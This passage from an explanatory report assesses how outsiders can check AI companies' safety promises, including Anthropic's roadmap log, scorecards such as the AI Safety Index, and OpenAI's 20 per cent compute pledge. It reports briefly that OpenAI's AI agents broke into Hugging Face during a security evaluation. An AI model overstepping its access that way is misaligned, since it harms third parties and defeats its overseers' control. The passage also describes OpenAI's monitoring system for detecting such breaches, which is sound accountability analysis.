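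Anthropic says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious merely because it can't achieve them. Moving staff to more urgent work is a different reason, and it may have been the right decision. In February the company had also allowed about six months for each project to answer its main questions, and the new date was still within that period. But outsiders can't distinguish a sensible change of priorities from a project in trouble without seeing who was working on what and whether the more urgent work benefited from the move. The goal for that work is not due until July 2027.

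On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. Staff had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much the environments reduced productivity. They had also listed the necessary controls and begun putting them into production. They had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work".

Whether this counts as a shortfall depends on whether it is judged against the whole project or only the phase with a deadline. The project description included physical security controls from the start, but the phase required only an inventory and a preliminary analysis. Anthropic exceeded the phase's requirements by building prototypes. An outside scorer could reasonably rate the phase "complete" and the project "partial". The archive labels both moonshot goals "Completed September 30, 2026", without distinguishing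 the phase from the project.

The work appears to have continued. In October, Anthropic said it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, five months after doubting that isolated networks were feasible. According to Mathur, it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models by the end of November. Mathur does not say whether the clusters resulted from the moonshot project.

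The evidence for the other project is better. Anthropic had promised a prototype by 30 September and reported one that works on production inference, the everyday running of its models. It also reported that it now signs all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If the account is accurate, at least the signing has gone beyond a prototype and is in regular use. The system has caught one rare and harmless glitch, so it can detect at least some errors. Anthropic has not reported a serious attempt to fool the system, which would be needed to find out whether it would catch a skilled attacker.

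The company also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because several methods might give it enough assurance and the old name suggested only one. This is a reasonable technical judgement, but the new name also drops "provable", the most demanding word in the original goal.

### The data-retention report

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which assures them that the company doesn't keep sensitive information. This makes misuse harder to detect, so the company set a goal of writing a comprehensive internal report by 1 April on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on 29 March and sent it to the company's leadership.

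In the goal's opening paragraph, Anthropic promised to "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on this analysis, but the details below required only that, within six weeks, it either publish a new goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, and labelled the original goal "Completed May 5, 2026". It explained that it was already undertaking a major project to improve data retention for certain future models and would publish its thinking. It said a separate goal with a date would not help because other internal processes would put enough pressure on the people doing the work.

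Anthropic did what the detailed wording required. Readers can learn from the label that a report exists, that leaders received it, and that somebody decided against a new goal, but not what the report recommended or whether the company now handles any customer's data differently. The project that followed could be more ambitious than any goal Anthropic would have published. But it is no longer on the roadmap, so it has no public deadline and nobody outside the company can say that it is late. On the scale proposed earlier, the report would be "completed, according to the company" and the change in practice "not publicly verifiable".

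### The roadmap for policymakers

Another of the February goals was to develop and share, by 1 July, "a set of ambitious policy proposals" for managing the industry's risks worldwide without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of AI or slowing its development in democracies. Anthropic had in mind regulation that gets stricter as models become more dangerous, from transparency and basic oversight for today's models to rules closer to those for nuclear energy or finance for the most dangerous future ones. Mowshowitz was surprised that the company didn't already have such a plan.

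On 8 July, Anthropic wrote that it considered its Advanced AI Framework to fulfil the goal. The log has no publication date for the framework, so readers can't tell from it whether the company met the 1 July deadline or missed it by a few days. A larger difficulty is that the goal included no test for what counted as "ambitious", so Anthropic could choose a document and decide that it qualified. Readers can check this claim more easily than the one about the data-retention report, because they can compare the framework with the goal. Fulfilling the goal required only that the company put forward proposals, not that the proposals affect legislation.

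By October, Anthropic had written that its policy framework concentrated on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems, whereas governments might also need to control the pace of AI development. It also replaced the completed goal with two new ones, as it had said in July it would. The first is a proposal for how governments can support embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who work inside AI companies. The second is a framework on pace, for which Anthropic will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

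As with data retention, Anthropic can meet the goal about pace by deciding not to act, as long as it says so. That wording is sensible for research whose answer might be no. But the company can fail only by staying silent, so a tracker that counts "goals met" should treat such a goal differently from one that requires a result.

An essay by Anthropic's chief executive may provide an early test of how the company scores these goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation that, according to Mathur, cover both embedded evaluators and the pace of development. If Anthropic applies the same standard as in July, it could decide that the essay fulfils both goals.

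### Other ways of reporting

Signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to report publicly on implementation, but the commitments don't specify a format. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris summit in February 2025, is a narrative of the company's activities, with sections on severe risks from frontier models, general safety practices, and social benefits. It doesn't quote the commitments, so readers who want to check them have to compare it with the Seoul text themselves.

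Self-reporting works quite well for some commitments. The signatories agreed to name risk thresholds, and OpenAI reports that it could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. They agreed to assign responsibilities, and OpenAI names its safety teams, an internal advisory group and a board committee that can delay releases. They also agreed to provide sufficient resources, but OpenAI's update gives no figures for staff or compute devoted to safety.

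The update has no status labels and no list of unfinished work. It lists six system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that accompany models, and OpenAI adds that it will publish one for its "deep research" tool before expanding access to it. This is the closest the update comes to an open item, and it implies that some customers were already using the tool without a published system card. Other entries have little to do with safety. For example, OpenAI includes a telephone number for talking to ChatGPT among its efforts to make AI benefit everyone.

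OpenAI was much more specific in August 2026, when it had bad news to report. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. On 18 August, it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) how it had slowed down.

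In this post, OpenAI separates work it has finished from work it has only begun. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It had "defined and started implementing" stricter security requirements for research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of tasks involving Astra were also on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

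OpenAI's description of its new monitoring system is detailed enough for someone with inside access to contradict. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

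OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute used by the work it monitors. That percentage is relative to the monitored work, not the company's total compute, and is separate from the fifth of its compute that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023.

The August post has no target dates for the remaining work and no change log. Readers had to find a separate September post to learn that OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Anthropic's format is better for following one item over several months, but OpenAI's post has more information about how a safeguard works than most of the short entries in Anthropic's log.

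Anthropic also uses looser formats. It organises its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) around five "pillars", one of which is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". That describes a hoped-for state of the world, which no company could declare complete on its own authority. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Most of her examples are useful applications, such as designing proteins and speeding up reports on an Ebola outbreak, which are evidence that the technology helps people but not that the company has carried out its safety commitments. The report closes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

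A common format could make it easier to compare companies. Under the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, developers can answer a shared questionnaire about how they apply a voluntary code of conduct. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes their answers. When everyone answers the same questions, vague or missing answers are easier to spot than in a company's own free-form account. But the companies still write the answers, and a description of a policy is weaker evidence than a log or a test result. A questionnaire also can't replace a change log, because readers who compare two years' answers may see that something changed without learning why.

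### How far to trust a company's own account

The best argument for self-reporting is that a company has information nobody else can get. No outsider could have discovered from public records that Anthropic had put off physical security controls in its mock-up, or that OpenAI's monitoring had missed some training runs. The companies published both facts, though neither was flattering. GovAI, whose initial reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", became more positive partly because of this transparency. It also notes that the old policy referred to stricter future safeguards without clearly defining them, whereas the roadmap has concrete goals that outsiders can use to judge progress.

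Anthropic argues that a public goal acts as a "forcing function". Many of the goals need people from several departments to work together, sometimes to the detriment of commercial projects, and a published deadline gives them a reason to do so. The company says its earlier policy had this effect on the protections it introduced against theft and weapons-related misuse.

The roadmap's record so far gives this argument only modest support. Anthropic finished its red-teaming goal almost three months early, but it is unclear whether the deadline helped or was simply generous. It moved the mock-up's deadline as soon as other work seemed more important. On data retention, it argued that internal pressure was enough. That may be true, but a company could say the same about any goal it would rather not publish.

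The main criticism, made by GovAI, is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Apart from the yearly check on procedure, version 3.0 requires independent review only of Risk Reports that cover highly capable models and have significant redactions. It requires no outside review of whether the work on the roadmap was good enough. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Anthropic could then show that it made the promised effort even if it failed to solve a research problem.

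Mowshowitz goes further, writing of version 3.0, "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He thinks the old policy's fixed safety levels were meant to constrain Anthropic, or at least make it admit that it had broken a promise. The change log partly addresses this concern, since Anthropic has had to explain a postponed deadline and a retired goal in public. But Anthropic could make both changes on its own authority, and his larger objection is that a policy this flexible requires readers to trust the company. The log is a reason to trust Anthropic's record-keeping somewhat more, but it can't show what the company would do if a goal became very expensive.

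Even an honest company can be wrong about itself. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. It later discovered that its bioweapon filters had been off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were still off when the company published that report, which hadn't considered the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the missing filters increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its February rating from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

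Outside readers can catch some kinds of error. In a May review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR added that, based on the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the section's conclusion. But such reviewers usually start from the company's description of the facts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

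A reviewer working this way can find a miscounted survey or a weak argument, but is unlikely to find a platform that the company forgot to include, because that requires knowing what is happening on the platform itself. The Next Web reports that Anthropic confirmed a second failure involving the same contractor platforms after a tip from outside the company in April.

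## Scores and checks made from public records

Outsiders can compare what a company has published with what it promised, without relying on the company's own verdict. Some score many companies at once using a rubric, a written list of criteria for awarding points. Others wait until a company releases a model and then look for the document it promised to publish. Both methods are cheap and don't need the company's permission, but they depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

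### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text. They split the red-teaming commitment into three indicators: whether a company tests with its own staff, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks the text lists, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves.

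For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, the researchers looked for documents the company had published by 31 December 2024, such as safety frameworks, model documentation and bug bounty rules. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed and read the pages it returned. They excluded leaks, news reports and other people's analysis, so a company controlled its own score through what it published. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship model.

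Two of the researchers scored every combination separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. If both had awarded points at the final average rate of 53.3 per cent, they would have agreed by chance about half the time (0.533² + 0.467² = 0.502). That implies a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.51, much better than the federal IT ratings, where agreement was no better than chance. Still, two colleagues reading the same files, with criteria they were refining as they went, disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. They attributed this mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

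OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent (four points), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 per cent. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, we can learn little from the high scores about whether signing changed anything.

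| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The highest average is partly a result of how the researchers scored companies. They gave companies full credit for marking types of content they did not produce, and half of the companies made no audio or image models. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent.

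Commitments with more indicators also count for more in the total score. Public reporting makes up almost a quarter of the total because its text happened to divide into seven indicators, which vary in difficulty. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. They differ only because the text lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among eleven companies with no points, while the table of indicators gives it all three points. The result is poor either way, as ten other companies scored nothing and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points.

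### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero if they found no relevant document or if the documents provided too little evidence. Adobe said that it red-teamed its image generator internally, but got a zero because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Amazon got a zero for insider threat detection because the researchers found no evidence specific to its flagship model. Anthropic described its tools for managing access but did not specifically say that it restricted access to model weights. Any of these companies could have regularly followed the practice being scored.

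Of the eight commitments, only public reporting required companies to publish anything. A score of zero on that commitment is close to proof of a broken promise, assuming the researchers didn't overlook a document. A zero for security is much weaker evidence, because a company with excellent protections may have good reasons to keep them secret.

This makes it possible to estimate a rough range for a company's actual compliance. Apple earned four points and missed six of the seven public-reporting indicators, which a company fails if it publishes nothing. If those ten results are right and Apple did everything else without disclosing it, it met 24 of the 30 indicators. Its true figure is therefore between 13 and 80 per cent, and the published score is the bottom of that range.

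Even the bottom of the range can be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum that shares information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute. The researchers did not assume that anyone had shared information about risks there.

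Their main defence of scoring silence as zero is that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. This argument is persuasive for basic facts, such as whether a company has an insider threat programme, but less so for details of how the programme works. They also recommend that signatories report what they did about each commitment six months after making it. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's voluntary commitments beside its actions, but note that such a page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

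### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers much more than commitments. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies twice a year. One of the index's indicators records what each company has done about the Seoul commitments.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute labelled the safety frameworks of Anthropic and xAI "substantially implemented", meaning that most of the policies, processes and safeguards in them were "fully implemented and operational". It labelled those of OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai "in progress". For Google DeepMind and Meta, the institute said the extent of implementation was unclear. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not signed.

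The top label has a demanding definition, but the evidence for it is weak because the institute relied on the companies' own survey answers. Taken alone, the labels put xAI level with Anthropic and ahead of OpenAI, although the panel gave xAI a D overall in the same edition. By the next edition, reviewers had found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed risk threshold to a decision about releasing a model, and they considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's practice may have lapsed, or its survey answer may have described a fairly thin framework that was mostly in place.

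The institute recorded a published framework for Z.ai in November 2025 but recorded none in its next report. METR's December 2025 list also has no framework from the company, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai. Z.ai may have published something that some researchers counted as a framework and others did not.

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Five companies answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not.

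Seven reviewers, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they had the expertise to judge. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from general agreement or from a B and a D, or which of a company's practices lowered its grade.

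Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

OpenAI's grade shows why a single letter shouldn't be given much weight. It fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just past the boundary at 2.3, and one passage of the report still calls it a C+. Between editions the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, and either could account for a change of 0.03. Those changes are less likely to explain the fall in xAI's score, from 1.17 to 0.65.

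The summer reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its policy. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in its earlier versions. This finding is stronger than most of the grades because anyone can check it by comparing two dated versions of a published framework.

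The institute acknowledges that it can confirm little. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues kept such indicators even though many of the scores were zero, whereas the institute mostly chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. This avoids some misleading zeros, but it can leave an important practice out of the index.

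There are also objections to who does the grading and what they grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Some indicators are unrelated to keeping promises, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

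Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add safety controls suited to their own needs. This is a fair point about the grades for safeguards, but a company that releases its model weights can still publish how it tests them. Openness therefore doesn't explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, had no published safety framework more than a year after the deadline.

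### A check against the Seoul deadline

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, took a narrower approach with its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It compared the sixteen original signatories' safety policies with what they had promised to publish by 10 February 2025, the deadline reported by EIN Presswire (2025). The tracker grades policies mainly as written, but also considers implementation where there is evidence of it.

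Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project announced that most signatories had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". Its press release, which appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. The quoted phrase presumably means that each company missed at least one component, but it could also be read to mean that each missed all of them.

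A company failed the Midas Project's test whether it had published an incomplete policy or none at all. The difference matters for Meta, xAI and Mistral, because METR's December 2025 list includes frameworks from the first two but none from Mistral. A good tracker would separate the two cases. The Seoul text makes this fairly easy because it lists the parts that a framework should have, such as thresholds and assigned responsibilities, and an observer can check each one.

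A policy can also include every part the commitment requires but weaken some of them with a disclaimer, for example that the company may depart from its plans. Whether such a policy fulfills the commitment is a matter of interpretation, and a tracker should state which interpretation it uses.

### Where the scorers agree

| Company | Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | Future of Life Institute label, November 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 |
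|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Substantially implemented | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | In progress | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | Unclear | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | Unclear | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Not scored | Substantially implemented | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | In progress | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | Not signed | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
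| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not signed | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | F (0.33) |

Wang and colleagues and the institute's panel both scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and ranked them in the same order except that the top two swap places. They disagree much more about how good the companies are. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI kept 83 per cent of its White House promises, while the panel gave it a C.

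Much of that gap exists because the two sets of scores measured different things. Some of the White House commitments are easy to meet, and a company could earn points by joining a consortium or describing its product. The institute's reviewers compared companies with what they thought safety required, which is why no company scored above a D+ for existential safety. Wang and colleagues used only company documents, while the institute's reviewers also saw news reports and lawsuits. In the domain for current harms, they cited lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's and Google's products had contributed to suicides. The summer index also came out eighteen months after the cut-off for the White House scores, and the industry had changed a lot in that time.

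*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the Stanford University research centre CRFM, measures only how much companies disclose about their models. Google and OpenAI scored zero in the category for basic model information, such as size and architecture, although Wang and colleagues had given both full credit for reporting their models' capabilities. Both results can be right because the White House commitments covered reporting on what models could do but not on how companies had built them.

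The Stanford CRFM results are also relevant to Mistral's complaint. The five developers of open models outscored the eight developers of closed models in every area, so a scorecard that measures transparency can favour openness. But Mistral was among the companies that scored no points for model information, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half.

Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scorers share criteria and sources. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of them, and also used SaferAI's evidence. Its reviewers chose the grades themselves, but if SaferAI had misread a framework, both scorecards could easily contain the mistake. Nearly all scorers also start from the same company documents, so an exaggeration in a system card can raise a company's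 marks across scorecards.

### Checks on the day of release

Observers can catch a missing safety report sooner by looking for it on the day a company releases a model than by waiting for a scorecard published once or twice a year. They find the version of the commitment in force that day, note what it required the company to publish, and save a copy of whatever is there. If the report is missing, they keep checking and record how late it is. The company can't reasonably cite secrecy for the delay, because it promised to make the report public.

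Disputes are usually about what counts as a release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. It published a short one on 16 April, 22 days later. Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The model became generally available in June, so the card was early by that standard.

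Critics answered that the public had been using the model since March, whatever Google called it, and that the first card contained little about severe risks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

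The texts support each side in part. In 2023 Google agreed to publish reports on significant new public releases, with no exception for experimental ones. But neither that commitment nor the Seoul text requires a report on the day of release. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, which Google says it did. They also promised to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments, but set no deadline for any particular model. The fairest entry in a tracker would be "published 22 days after public release; company says the release was experimental". A flat "broken" is harder to justify, but "published" alone would hide the three weeks in which people could use the model and nobody outside the company could read about its risks.

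Companies choose labels such as "experimental" and "preview" themselves, which makes it hard to say when a model was released. The same problem arose with OpenAI's deep research tool, which some customers were apparently using before its system card came out. A tracker can avoid arguing about labels by counting a model as released when people outside the company and its chosen testers can first use it.

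Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3 Deep Think raises the separate question of whether a change to an existing product needs its own report. Deep Think is a mode in which the model uses much more computing power on a hard question, partly by exploring several lines of thought at once. Google had published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A company can argue that the underlying model is already documented and that an improved mode is closer to a change of settings than to a new model. The counterargument is that danger depends on what a system can do, and using more computing power to answer a question can make the system considerably more capable. The elicitation techniques missing from some of Anthropic's early tests can have a similar effect.

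The second argument seems better to me, but it doesn't mean that every update needs a long new report. An observer needs a dated statement of whether the company tested the updated mode at the level of computing power that customers can buy, and what it found. If the earlier tests already covered this, one sentence and a link would be enough. Without such a statement, the check should record that the older card exists but isn't confirmed to apply to the update.

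Even a report published on time can miss the riskiest period. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was complete only after some period of broad use inside the company. An observer who measures from public release won't see that period. The method is best at detecting late or missing documents, especially where a law requires them, as in the later dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

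### Do scores reward vague promises?

If a tracker simply counts kept promises, companies that promise little can easily score well. Suppose one company promises "appropriate testing" and runs two tests, while another promises ten named tests before every release and runs nine. The first company would have a perfect record and the second would have broken its promise, even though it did far more testing. Companies that notice this will make vaguer promises or stop making them.

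The White House scores allow a partial test of this objection, because every company signed much the same text and some parts are more specific than others. Seven of the sixteen companies got the point for internal red-teaming, but only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got it for covering every risk on the list. As the objection predicts, the more specific requirement was much harder to meet, even though the subject and the companies were the same.

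But vague wording can also lead to low scores. One loosely worded sentence in the commitments mentions both "protecting children" and "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Eleven companies got the point for protecting children, but only two got the point for empowering these teams. To earn it, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. The scorers added this demanding test, which isn't in the commitments. Anyone scoring a vague promise has to decide what it means, and a strict scorer can make it as hard to satisfy as a precise one. The company may then reasonably object that it never promised to meet that standard.

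The usual reply to the objection is that scorers can mark companies down for vagueness, as the Future of Life Institute does. On its scorecard, a company gains by promising more, even if it sometimes falls short. Its indicators for safety frameworks include whether a company turns its general attitude to risk into measurable thresholds, and reviewers repeatedly criticised companies for failing to do this. Anthropic got the best grade in this domain, a B-, largely because its framework was the most detailed. Mistral and DeepSeek, which had no frameworks, each got an F.

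The four companies that the reviewers accused of weakening their pause pledges also have the four highest overall grades, so they did not rank lower for having made pledges. The publicity may have hurt them, though, because the Axios headline was about companies retreating from their promises, and a company that never promised to pause can't be accused of retreating. Executives who care more about headlines than grades could conclude that it is safer to promise nothing.

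Scoring promises on vagueness creates its own problems. A single grade that combines how good a promise is with whether the company kept it can give the same C to a strong promise that was half kept and a modest one that was fully kept. Rewarding precision alone would also be a mistake, since "we will run at least one test" is precise but nearly worthless. A numerical threshold isn't an improvement if nobody knows how the number relates to harm.

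It is better to give a vague promise no mark for compliance. In the example above, the tracker would label "appropriate testing" as "too vague to assess" and leave it out of the company's total of kept promises. The first company's record would then be none out of none, and the second's would be nine tests out of ten, with the missing test named.

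## Evidence on money, computing power and staff

A company can publish a good safety framework without paying anybody to follow it. Outsiders could check for this using budgets, compute allocations and staff lists, but AI companies keep most of them private. Outsiders instead have to infer the resources behind a commitment from announcements, leaks, resignations and financial filings. The case with the most evidence is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Three years later, people still disagree about whether OpenAI broke this promise, partly because they interpret it differently.

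### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and the team aimed to work out within four years how to do this for systems much smarter than humans. In the opening lines of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI introduces the team and promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many other teams to contribute.

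The words "secured to date" made the pledge a share of a fixed amount, which excluded compute that OpenAI would acquire later but might have included chips it had ordered and not yet received. People soon left these words out, including Leike, who wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

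OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never got close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers can ask for extra "flex" compute between OpenAI's quarterly budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned this team down. Most said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start.

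Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing shares they had already earned. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares from former employees who criticised it, though Altman said it had never done so. People who take that risk usually have something substantial to report. But these sources knew most about the compute their own team had received, and might not have known how much other teams were using for similar research.

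OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman first responded to Leike by saying "he's right we have a lot more to do" (quoted in The Blaze). In a July 2024 letter, five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They left out the words "secured to date" and widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

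Kwon's letter still referred to compute that OpenAI "had secured", but described the pledge as always having covered safety work throughout the company. In a looser post on 1 August, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024), Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least a fifth of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* then described him as reaffirming a pledge of at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources. Just over a year after OpenAI pledged a fifth of a fixed amount of compute to one research problem, the pledge was being publicly described as a fifth of all its compute for any kind of safety work.

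OpenAI is right that it never clearly promised the whole 20 per cent to the Superalignment team, since its 2023 text said it expected other teams to contribute. But the text limited the compute to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than "safety efforts across the entire company".

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Mowshowitz quotes its findings about the pledge in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for profitable work, but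 OpenAI disputes this.

Summaries such as Tech Brew's soon spread the 1–2 per cent figure but added no new evidence. Even the New Yorker's four sources may include some of Kahn's six.

### Twenty per cent of what?

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total tripled every year, a hypothetical rate chosen for illustration. A fixed 20 units would be a fifth of the total on the day of the announcement but only about 2.2 per cent (20 ÷ 900) two years later.

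The pledge also didn't specify how OpenAI would spread the compute over four years. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 to 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The table shows how the constant 20 per cent and 5 per cent versions shrink as a share of OpenAI's total compute.

| Date | Total compute | 20 units as a share of the total | 5 units as a share of the total |
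|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
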